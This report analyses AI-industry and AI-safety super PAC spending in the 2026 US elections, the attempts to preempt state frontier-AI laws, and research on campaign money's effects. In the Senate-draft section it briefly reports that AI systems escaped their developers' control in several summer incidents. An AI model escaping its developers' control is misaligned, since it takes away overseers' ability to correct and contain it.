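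Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, who won by about five points against a Republican backed by Public First. That race was the clearest general-election contest between the two networks, and Leading the Future's side spent less than a third as much as Public First's. Gage is a little too harsh in writing that Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered. Gage counts Graham, Flint and Buckhout as losses, but the group's money for Buckhout went to her primary, which she won.

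In Colorado, Public First helped a Democrat backed by pro-regulation donors unseat a Republican incumbent. In Alabama, it helped Marques win the Republican primary and backed him in the general election, but he lost to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures, even though the district had been redrawn to favor Republicans.

Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53 and matters more for AI policy than anyone in the table. He won San Francisco's House seat, Gage reports. The seat was safe for Democrats, so his win had nothing to do with the national swing. Congress will now have a member who has written frontier AI legislation, which the campaign against Bores was meant to prevent.

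All four Senate candidates supported by Alliance for a Better Future lost. Gage counts the group as an industry ally, but its platform calls for safeguards, so the losses are better evidence of how Republican Senate candidates fared than of how voters feel about deregulation.

Four races with crypto or AI money were still too close to call the morning after the election. Flint later lost in Montana, and according to Gage, so did Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican, and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Guardrails Alliance had spent against all three. In the fourth race, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, also lost, and White lists his defeat among Fairshake's losses.

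### Why wins and losses do not measure the ads

Suppose ten Republicans are running in identical districts. Each would get 51% of the vote in an ordinary year, but a national swing cuts that to 45%. A super PAC runs ads for five of them, which raise their share to 47%. All ten lose, so the super PAC's record is zero wins in five races even though its ads added two points. A rival whose ads had no effect could have had five wins in five races that year by supporting Democrats who were heading for 54%.

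Comparing the five candidates the ads supported with the other five gives the correct answer, two points, but only because the districts are identical. Real super PACs choose their races. If this one had picked five candidates heading for 43% of the vote, its ads would have lifted them to 45%, the same as the candidates it ignored, and the ads would seem to have had no effect. If it had picked the five strongest candidates, the ads would seem much more effective than they were.

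The swing in 2026 was large enough to hide an effect of this size. Gage reports that Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo from The Bench, a Democratic group that promotes candidates in difficult areas, counts 33 Democrats who won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by at least ten points. In *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, Zimmermann (2026) interprets the result as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined, an explanation that does not depend on AI money.

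The Public First network supported candidates of both parties for the same reasons, but its Democrats did far better. The four Democrats Gage lists all won: Rutinel, Wiener, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Of the five Republicans, only Ricketts won. Carlos De La Cruz of Texas lost even though groups skeptical of AI had spent more than $1 million supporting him, according to Rouhandeh. The national swing is a much better explanation than Public First's ads, which are unlikely to have worked only for Democrats.

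Places where AI money was less important offer a rough comparison for South Carolina. Trump won the state by about 18 points in 2024 and Graham lost it by 4.4, a shift of about 22 points. The Bench reports shifts of 25.5 points in the Texas Senate race, for which White lists only crypto money, and 14.1 points in South Carolina's 1st District. The statewide shift falls between those two. Graham did considerably worse than the Republican in the 1st District, which could mean that the attacks on her as the data center candidate hurt, that she was a weak candidate, or that the coastal district swings less than the rest of the state. The Bench's figures also cover its own candidates, who were probably stronger than average.

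The groups that attacked industry-backed candidates have the most impressive record, but it has the same problem. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. Gage calls this 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so ten candidates lost, nine of them Republicans. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

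Gomez is the exception, because a swing toward Democrats cannot explain a sitting Democrat's loss. Guardrails Alliance may have affected the result. But several Democratic incumbents had lost primaries that year without AI super PACs playing a part, and voters tired of incumbents could have removed Gomez too.

### What the networks and reporters concluded

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, and its co-leader Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." The first claim is partly fair, since Leading the Future gained little from its largest bet. Carson's claim is hard to reconcile with the defeat of most of the Republicans Public First backed. Neither claim distinguishes the network's contribution from the effect of a Democratic landslide.

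Leading the Future did not claim to have won much. Gage reports that it told Politico it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". The group had more than $20 million left to spend, which makes that commitment plausible, but the statement also puts off any judgment of its strategy for another two years.

Reporters disagreed mostly about why the spending failed. In a report cited by Stan, Wired said Leading the Future barely affected the midterms because it spent mainly on safe seats. Sataua's tally for Fortune shows that most Republicans supported by AI networks lost, whichever network had supported them. That pattern fits an explanation based on party better than one based on voters' views of AI policy.

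White was harsher. By her count on November 4, crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by then, spending $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. She also found that nearly three-quarters of the two industries' money had gone to competitive races. That share is far above The Intercept's 5%, but it includes crypto money, and crypto groups spent $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. The AI spending she lists for the nine losses totals only about $7 million, so her conclusion that the money failed where it could have mattered applies mainly to crypto.

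White expects the losses to make legislators less afraid of these super PACs. If legislators believe the spending failed, it will deter them less, even if the ads shifted the vote by two points in every race.

### The data center votes

On Election Day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures that proposed restrictions on building data centers, according to CNBC figures quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). It won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

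The 41 places are not a representative sample of the country, because the people who put these questions on the ballot were often already fighting a project. Still, a 40 to 1 result is very unusual on any subject, and the places were in states with quite different politics.

The votes were much more about local concerns than the dangers of frontier models. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) points to electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting over these problems for years. Someone who votes against a data center because of its electricity use may have no opinion on whether OpenAI should hire an outside auditor.

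National surveys suggest wider unease. More than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI in a September CNN poll, Rouhandeh reports. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Few candidates had mentioned the issue two years earlier. The exit poll figure probably overstates the issue's effect on the result, because voters can call many things a major factor, and many who gave this answer would have voted for the same party anyway.

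### Candidates who ran against AI money

Guardrails Alliance commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the candidate, according to Bot Mutiny. Guardrails Alliance wants candidates to fear losing votes this way, and people readily tell pollsters they dislike special interests. The result also depends on voters knowing about the help, and few Americans had heard of Leading the Future, so the money would hurt a candidate only if an opponent talked about it.

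Andrews used the AI money against Graham, calling her "Data Center Darline". The nickname linked an unfamiliar super PAC to data centers, which voters already disliked. This may have reduced Graham's $4.8 million advantage or even turned it into a net loss, though no published evidence shows how many votes it changed.

In Texas, Democrats campaigned on data centers more than on AI donors. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won the Senate race, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's race, had urged Governor Greg Abbott to halt data center projects until the legislature could pass restrictions. Both positions let the candidates talk about the cost of living, an issue that was also hurting Republicans elsewhere.

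Republicans could use this tactic too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, refused when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, then attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate. He won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and said he would keep working on AI policy. He is only one example, but he persisted despite pressure from both the industry and his own party's president.

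By October, Sledge saw general-election candidates competing to look like the stronger supporter of AI safety and regulation. Some will presumably care less once in office, but many evidently thought supporting AI rules was the safer position, even though Leading the Future had set out to make it politically dangerous.

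## The attempt to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

Federal preemption of state AI laws was the only concrete policy that Leading the Future advertised for in 2025, so its fate is the best available test of what the industry got for its money in Washington. Members of Congress proposed preemption in five different forms between May 2025 and September 2026, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. President Trump tried a different approach in December 2025 by signing an executive order against state AI laws.

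### The case for one national standard

Developers train a frontier model once and sell it across the country. They are unlikely to build a separate version for Illinois, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for everyone, including people who had no vote on them. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, the outbreak will also spread beyond the state whose auditors missed the problem. The federal government has classified intelligence about weapons and could suspend a model nationwide. States have much less expertise, and they would compete with one another for the few people who know how to audit a frontier model.

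Preemption may also help lawmakers who want strict rules, because companies want it badly enough to concede a lot in return. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, made roughly this argument for a bill that included preemption, calling the risks a "four-alarm fire" and saying Congress needed "a bill like this that can actually pass", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. A bill without preemption might be better on paper but attract too few Republicans to pass.

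The more common complaint, that companies face a patchwork of fifty sets of rules, is weaker for frontier developers than for other AI companies. The California, New York and Illinois laws are so similar that a developer can meet most of the requirements of all three by hiring an auditor each year and reporting incidents within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. The complaint is stronger against the hundreds of state bills on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, which affect far more businesses.

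### The case for state laws

States have passed laws on frontier developers, while Congress has discussed such laws for years without passing one. States can also try different approaches and learn from each other. Illinois adopted the audits that New York had dropped, and the federal bills of 2026 drew heavily on state laws.

A single federal regulator is also a single target for lobbying. If states may not add their own rules, a company that wins over the Commerce Department escapes oversight everywhere, whereas otherwise it would still have to deal with several state attorneys general. Carpenter and Moss give a fairly close precedent, in which federal banking regulators set aside state mortgage laws. One weakness of this argument is that money has more influence in a state race than in a congressional one, so a company that can't capture Congress may still capture a state legislature.

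Congress can avoid some of this conflict by setting a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed, instead of a ceiling, which forbids them to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for a floor in September, writing that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". ARI's president, Brad Carson, also co-leads the Public First network. A floor protects the public if the federal rules turn out to be weak, but it gives companies much less of the uniformity they want.

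Whether a federal ceiling on state AI laws is a fair trade depends on the federal rules that come with it. The first two proposals in Congress came with no agreed rules.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, by a single vote. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, states could not have enforced laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. California had not yet enacted SB 53, and New York's legislature was still considering the RAISE Act. The moratorium would have made both laws, and the later Illinois law, unenforceable until 2035 without putting federal duties in their place.

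OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to pass it. Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, who wanted exceptions for laws protecting children and musicians. She then decided the exceptions were too weak and withdrew her support. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

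Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests. After Blackburn abandoned the deal, its supporters expected to lose and had little reason to defend it in public, and Cruz himself voted for removal. A better measure of the opposition is that supporters could not put together a majority in a Senate with 53 Republicans.

The industry's access to lawmakers probably explains how the moratorium got so far. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had voted for the House bill without knowing the moratorium was in it, so fear of a super PAC is unlikely to have influenced her vote. Leading the Future did not exist yet. The industry's allies were able to get the clause into a very long bill, but they lost it once enough people had read it.

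### The defense bill

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to preempt enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked at adding it to the defense authorization bill, to which members often try to attach unrelated measures because it passes every year. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. If the language had become law, California might never have enforced SB 53, its AI law due to take effect in January.

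The industry had more money in politics by this time. Leading the Future was already advertising for preemption and had just named Alex Bores as its first target. Republican leaders still left preemption out of the bill in early December. They needed Democratic votes to pass the bill in the Senate, and some prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed overriding the states.

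Members did not go along with preemption even when it was part of a larger bill they were going to pass anyway. This may suggest that few of them feared the super PAC, but the evidence is weak because Leading the Future had only just started spending and had not yet defeated anyone.

### Trump's order of December 11, 2025

A few days later, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A photograph published with Levy (2026), *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, shows Cruz, Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick standing beside him. A president cannot void a state law by order, so this one worked indirectly. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for draft legislation that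 would preempt state laws, with exceptions for areas such as child safety.

The order gave frontier developers no new duties. It criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by automated systems and has little to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 stayed in force, but California now had to consider that the federal government might sue.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In March the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development. A separate order in June created a voluntary federal review of new frontier models.

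States mostly continued to regulate AI after the order. Levy found in June that they were regulating it increasingly, though with narrower bills than before. He attributes the narrower bills to earlier vetoes by governors who thought broad bills were too hard on the industry. Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following month. If the order influenced any state, it was most likely New York, because Governor Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act while Trump was preparing the order.

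An order like this can still achieve part of what Congress refused to enact. A state has to pay lawyers even if it wins, and a legislature that depends on broadband grants may quietly drop a bill. Super PACs deter legislators in a similar way, but here the threat comes from the federal government and the target is a whole state. The order's legal basis looks fairly weak, however. Federal lawyers would have to persuade courts that existing federal law or the Constitution already overrides state AI rules, months after Congress considered overriding them and declined.

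### Gifts to Trump and what they explain

Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. Sam Altman, Meta, Google, Amazon and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, together around 2% of the about $239 million it raised. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., in the second half of 2025, as much as they gave to Leading the Future. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. became public only when the group filed its report at the end of January 2026, seven weeks after Trump signed the order.

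In June 2024, David Sacks hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that reportedly raised about $12 million. Trump later made him the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Trump's executive order on state AI laws gave Sacks a part in choosing which laws to challenge and in drafting federal legislation to override them. Sacks kept some of his AI-related investments under an ethics waiver.

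People with a financial interest in the order gave Trump money, and one of his fundraisers helped shape it, but this does not show that the gifts caused the order. There is no public evidence of a promise made in exchange for money, and some of the timing counts against a causal link. Trump's AI Action Plan had already proposed steering federal funds away from states with burdensome AI rules in July 2025, before the Brockmans gave their $25 million. Their gift may have been a reward or a way to stay on good terms with Trump, but it cannot have been the source of the policy.

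Musk fits even less well. He was by far the largest AI donor to Trump, but he had supported SB 1047, and he fell out with Trump in mid-2025. His money may have helped elect a president who opposed state AI laws, but that was probably not why he spent it. The companies that gave to the inauguration also had other business before the government, including antitrust cases, tariffs and export controls.

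The evidence for access is better. Trump sided with AI investors against several Republican governors and some of his loyal supporters, such as Steve Bannon, on an issue where poll respondents favored regulation. He would have had little reason to do that if he were merely following his voters. One plausible explanation is that his main adviser on the subject was an investor. Another is the one Trump gave, that state rules would help China catch up, which he may well have believed because Sacks and others in the industry kept telling him so. Of all the federal episodes, the order comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since there is evidence of both industry intent and a policy shift. But there is no proof that the industry caused the shift, and no agreed account of the public interest.

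### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, for three years. FPF expected this to matter most for SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those three laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text drew no distinction between that and preemption. (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not have overridden the state laws, which is hard to reconcile with either account.)

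This time Congress would have replaced the state laws with federal requirements. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and undergo audits by federally licensed "independent verification organizations" every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. For most incidents, though, the draft adopted California's 15-day reporting deadline instead of the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. A developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. That is a heavy penalty for one long-running offense, but FPF notes that the state laws don't clearly cap the daily total, so a court applying them might impose several fines for the same day.

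The draft pleased neither side. The White House wanted preemption but was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state laws.

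ARI had also started advertising in Massachusetts that week, urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She later moved toward ARI's position, which warrants as much suspicion as a lawmaker's move toward the industry after an industry ad campaign. But many of her Democratic colleagues wanted the same changes, and she took more than five months to make the one that ARI cared about most.

### The FRONTIER Act

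Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the frontier rules in late July as the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Training above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; yearly compliance audit |
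| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Continuous assessment by an independent verification organization |

If one of these organizations found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable if the secretary made a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. None of the three state laws includes a similar power.

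In return, states would lose the right to impose new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. The sponsors had narrowed preemption so that it no longer threatened state laws on children, privacy or consumer protection, which was enough to win over the advocacy group Public Knowledge, Trahan announced. But the preemption still targeted frontier AI laws, and the three-year limit was gone, so states would lose this power permanently.

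Safety advocates were unusually divided over the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also supported it, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* explains that preemption would start immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore disappear long before anyone could carry out the federal one.

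ARI also objected to letting developers make the first decision about releasing a dangerous model. The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company might estimate a one in 10,000 chance that its model will help cause a million deaths, or 100 expected deaths, and release it because it expects the model's medical advances to save more lives than that. The outside assessor could disagree, but the company would make the first judgment, with billions of dollars at stake.

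Two critiques posted on the forum LessWrong found further gaps. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so a company could fire an employee who reported a danger to the new regulator. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the commerce secretary would have appointed the regulator without a Senate vote. Because that one appointee would have written the rules and licensed the auditors, the White House's friends in the industry would have become more important.

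### The Senate draft and the November revisions

AI systems escaped their developers' control in several incidents over the summer, and both chambers of Congress came under pressure to act. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The bill would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. California had given up on a duty of care when SB 1047 failed, so the senators were asking developers to accept much more regulation in exchange for preemption than the House had in 2025.

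On September 16, Rep. Lori Trahan and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Congress went into the election without passing anything.

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stronger laws and require the Senate to confirm the new regulator. Preemption had been the concession to Republicans and the industry, and Trahan needed it less once her party was about to control the House. The election therefore did influence the bill, but in the opposite direction from the one Leading the Future had paid for, and voters had mostly been concerned with other issues.

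### A higher price and a long delay

| Proposal | State frontier laws | New federal duties for developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years, later five | None | Removed, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, 2025 | Unenforceable | None agreed | Left out |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | In force, but open to lawsuits and funding threats | None | Signed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Displaced for three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits twice a year | Rewritten |
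| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Displaced permanently | Similar plans and reports, outside assessment, emergency orders | Revised |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Displaced | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models | Not passed |
| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | Stronger laws survive | As in the FRONTIER Act, under a Senate-confirmed regulator | Pending |

The terms of preemption proposals in Congress became steadily worse for developers as the industry's political spending grew. This is strong evidence that the spending did not get donors the law they wanted, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, since Congress might have passed strict rules with no preemption without any political spending. The summer's incidents and the public's growing dislike of AI probably did more to change the terms than either network of super PACs.

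Delay also benefits companies that want no federal rules. Each time a bill fails, they keep part of what they want, because the state laws left in place contain no duty of care and no power to suspend a model. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take models offline earlier in 2026, it had to use export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

The industry was only partly responsible for the delay. ARI and many Democrats also resisted the 2026 bills, because they would rather wait than give up the state laws. They may have been right, since the terms kept improving. But if a disaster happens before Congress acts, holding out will look much worse, and the companies that insisted on preemption will share the blame.

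### The position in early December 2026

The main federal arrangement at this point is "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary agreement that Trump published on September 29. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of turning its steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

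The Accord does not preempt any laws and carries no penalties. Its audit promise resembles what Illinois already requires, so it adds fairly little for developers covered there. The Accord may still help companies that oppose legislation, because they can now say the problem is being handled. Brockman, who had given Trump's super PAC $25 million, signed for OpenAI. But Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, which had opposed preemption without stronger federal safeguards, so signing was evidently not limited to Trump's donors.

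In the House, a second group is preparing a bill that would set minimum federal rules that states could exceed. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. It includes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states", which suggests at least some Republicans will vote for federal rules that let states go further. The sponsors are still asking for advice on the text, so its thresholds and audit rules may change.

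Some developers now ask for more than these bills contain. In September the four largest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). In November Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as pleading for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI had supported the moratorium eighteen months earlier.

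Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, as he had called Anthropic's earlier positions. There is some basis for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could help preserve its lead, but a compulsory wait would fall first on whichever company had the strongest model, while its rivals kept working. Karpf worried mainly that the industry would regulate itself, whereas Amodei's November plan gives the final decision to the government. Who benefits would depend on the details, especially which models have to wait and whether competitors can use those months to catch up.

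The new Congress convenes in January 2027, but Trump will be president for two more years. A bill that preserves state AI laws would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a few people with access to him could have more influence than all the members the super PACs helped elect.

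## What research finds about money, votes and legislation

Nobody can rerun the Bores primary or the Senate's vote on the moratorium without the money, so political scientists estimate its effect by running experiments or by comparing thousands of races and votes. Almost all of this research predates AI super PACs, and some of the best-known studies predate all super PACs. But the research covers far more cases than the AI industry has produced so far.

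### How far ads and campaign contact move voters

A super PAC that wants to decide an election has to change people's votes, which is very hard in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and ran nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare them with similar voters who were not contacted. In the last two months before a general election, contact moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. Contact many months earlier seemed to persuade more voters at first, but in the two existing studies that checked, the effect had faded by Election Day.

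The party label seems to be the main obstacle to persuading voters. By November, most voters know which party they support and have heard as much as they want to about the candidates. Primaries and ballot measures give them no party label to go by. Contact moved votes on ballot measures by 3.2 points on average. The estimate for primaries is higher, at 4.5 points, but it comes from only seven results. Its margin of error runs from minus 1.4 to plus 10.4, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide most close races.

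These experiments mostly tested mail, phone calls and visits, and included little television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) fills much of that gap with data on more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. One of its methods compares neighboring counties in the same state that are in different television markets, so they get their broadcasts from different cities. The counties may have similar voters but see different numbers of ads for each candidate. If the county with more Democratic ads also moved toward the Democrat relative to its neighbor, the ads are the likely reason.

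| Office | Gain in vote share from a lead of 100 ads (percentage points) | Cost per extra vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | About $365 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | About $200 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | About $125 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 | – |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | – |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | – |

Ads matter more for lesser offices because voters know less about the candidates. Someone who has watched a president for four years won't learn much from a 30-second ad, but an ad for a treasurer candidate might contain most of what they ever hear about that candidate. Sides and colleagues also found that ads worked mainly by changing opinions of the candidates and had no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out. Meta's Texas committee spent the most on the race for comptroller, a similarly obscure office.

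These effects are small, but Vavreck told The New Republic that "small does not mean inconsequential, especially in a close race." At $200 a vote, the $40 million that Fairshake's network spent to help Bernie Moreno in Ohio in 2024 would have won him about 200,000 votes, roughly his margin of victory. That probably overstates the ads' effect, because returns seem to diminish at very high levels of advertising, and all sides together spent more than $500 million on that race. At the same rate, the $4.8 million spent to support Darline Graham in South Carolina would have won her only 24,000 votes, far too few to save her seat.

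Sides and colleagues could not assign ads at random, and they left out primary ads. The best evidence therefore concerns general elections. AI super PACs spent most heavily in primaries, where there are good reasons to expect bigger effects but few good measurements of them.

### Corporate money in state elections

Before *Citizens United*, almost half the states had banned independent spending by corporations. The ruling voided those bans and changed much less in the other states. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compares the two groups and estimates that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning state House seats by about four percentage points. The timing makes this estimate less certain. The ruling came in January 2010 and Republicans won a landslide that November, and factors other than money may have made the landslide larger in the states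 that had bans.

Even if corporate money changed who won, it had no clear effect on state tax rates, tax breaks or revenue. *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson, 2023) reached this result by making the same comparison over the ten years after the ruling. The finding is discouraging for donors, since nearly every company wants lower taxes. A single industry seeking one technical change might do better, partly because fewer people would notice.

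### Why donors give so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, given how much government policy is worth to companies. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same puzzle in the 2000 elections. Candidates, parties and other groups raised and spent about $3 billion, while the federal government was spending $2 trillion a year. By one estimate they cite, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry saved a program worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. Returns like that should have attracted many more donors, but 40% of the Fortune 500 companies had no PAC, and only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came close to the legal limit.

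The paper argues that most donations are not investments. Most of the money came from individuals, who gave about $115 on average. They gave for much the same reasons people give to charity, such as caring about the cause or being asked by a friend. Companies could not buy much influence because politicians could raise enough money without them.

This explanation fits AI donors less well. The four people who supplied almost all the money in Leading the Future's main super PAC may have given partly out of conviction, but they have far more at stake than someone who gives $115. Tullock's question still applies to them, because the $180 million that AI donors had given by September 2026 is tiny compared with what their companies are worth. Either they doubted that more money would help or they thought this was enough.

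### Votes, meetings and effort

Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or appeared to make legislators less supportive. They then analyzed House members from 1978 to 1994, using the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's 0-to-100 ratings of how often each member voted its way. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs raised a member's rating by at most two points, while replacing the member with someone from the other party changed it by more than 30. When the researchers compared members only with their own records in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

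The most likely explanation is that donors mostly support legislators who already agree with them. But this kind of study can also miss influence. If a donor gives only to undecided legislators and wins half of them over, the recipients may still vote with the donor less often than allies who received nothing. The money would have changed votes, but in the data it would appear to have had no effect or even to have backfired. The review also mostly covers limited gifts to candidates, which are quite different from a threat to spend $10 million on attack ads.

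Donors do seem to get better access. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 House offices, all of the same party, for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The local CREDO members who would attend had all given to political campaigns, but only the emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices described them as "local campaign donors". The other emails called them local constituents.

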